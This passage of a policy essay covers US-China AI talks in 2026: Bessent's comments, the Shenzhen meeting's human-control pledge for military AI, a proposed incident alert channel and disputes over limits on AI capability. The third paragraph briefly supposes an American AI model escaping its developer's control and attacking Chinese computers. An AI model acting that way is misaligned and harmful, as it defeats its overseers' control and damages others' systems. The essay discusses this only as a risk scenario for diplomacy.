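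Bessent said on November 10 that the US-China AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

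The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and came three days after the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This second version would cover far fewer decisions, since an army makes thousands of minor decisions for each major one. The agreement extends one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither Trump nor Xi has explained how he would check that the other was complying.

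These steps could still prevent a war that neither side wants. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. An alert channel would help much less against preventive war, because a rival could receive every alert promptly and still fear a permanent American advantage. In 2026 the leaders did not agree to limit how powerful either country's AI may become or what the stronger country may do with it.

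China entered talks while the United States was ahead, as Anthropic's case for a wide lead would predict, but the United States was the one reluctant to accept limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that in September Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Their positions were similar in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). After that meeting, Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

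Xi gives up little by taking this position, because a country that is behind gains from any limit that slows the leader. His calls for human control therefore do not show that China would accept inspections or stop at an agreed limit if it were ahead. Washington could learn more by proposing a specific limit that both sides could verify, but it would have to accept the same limit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
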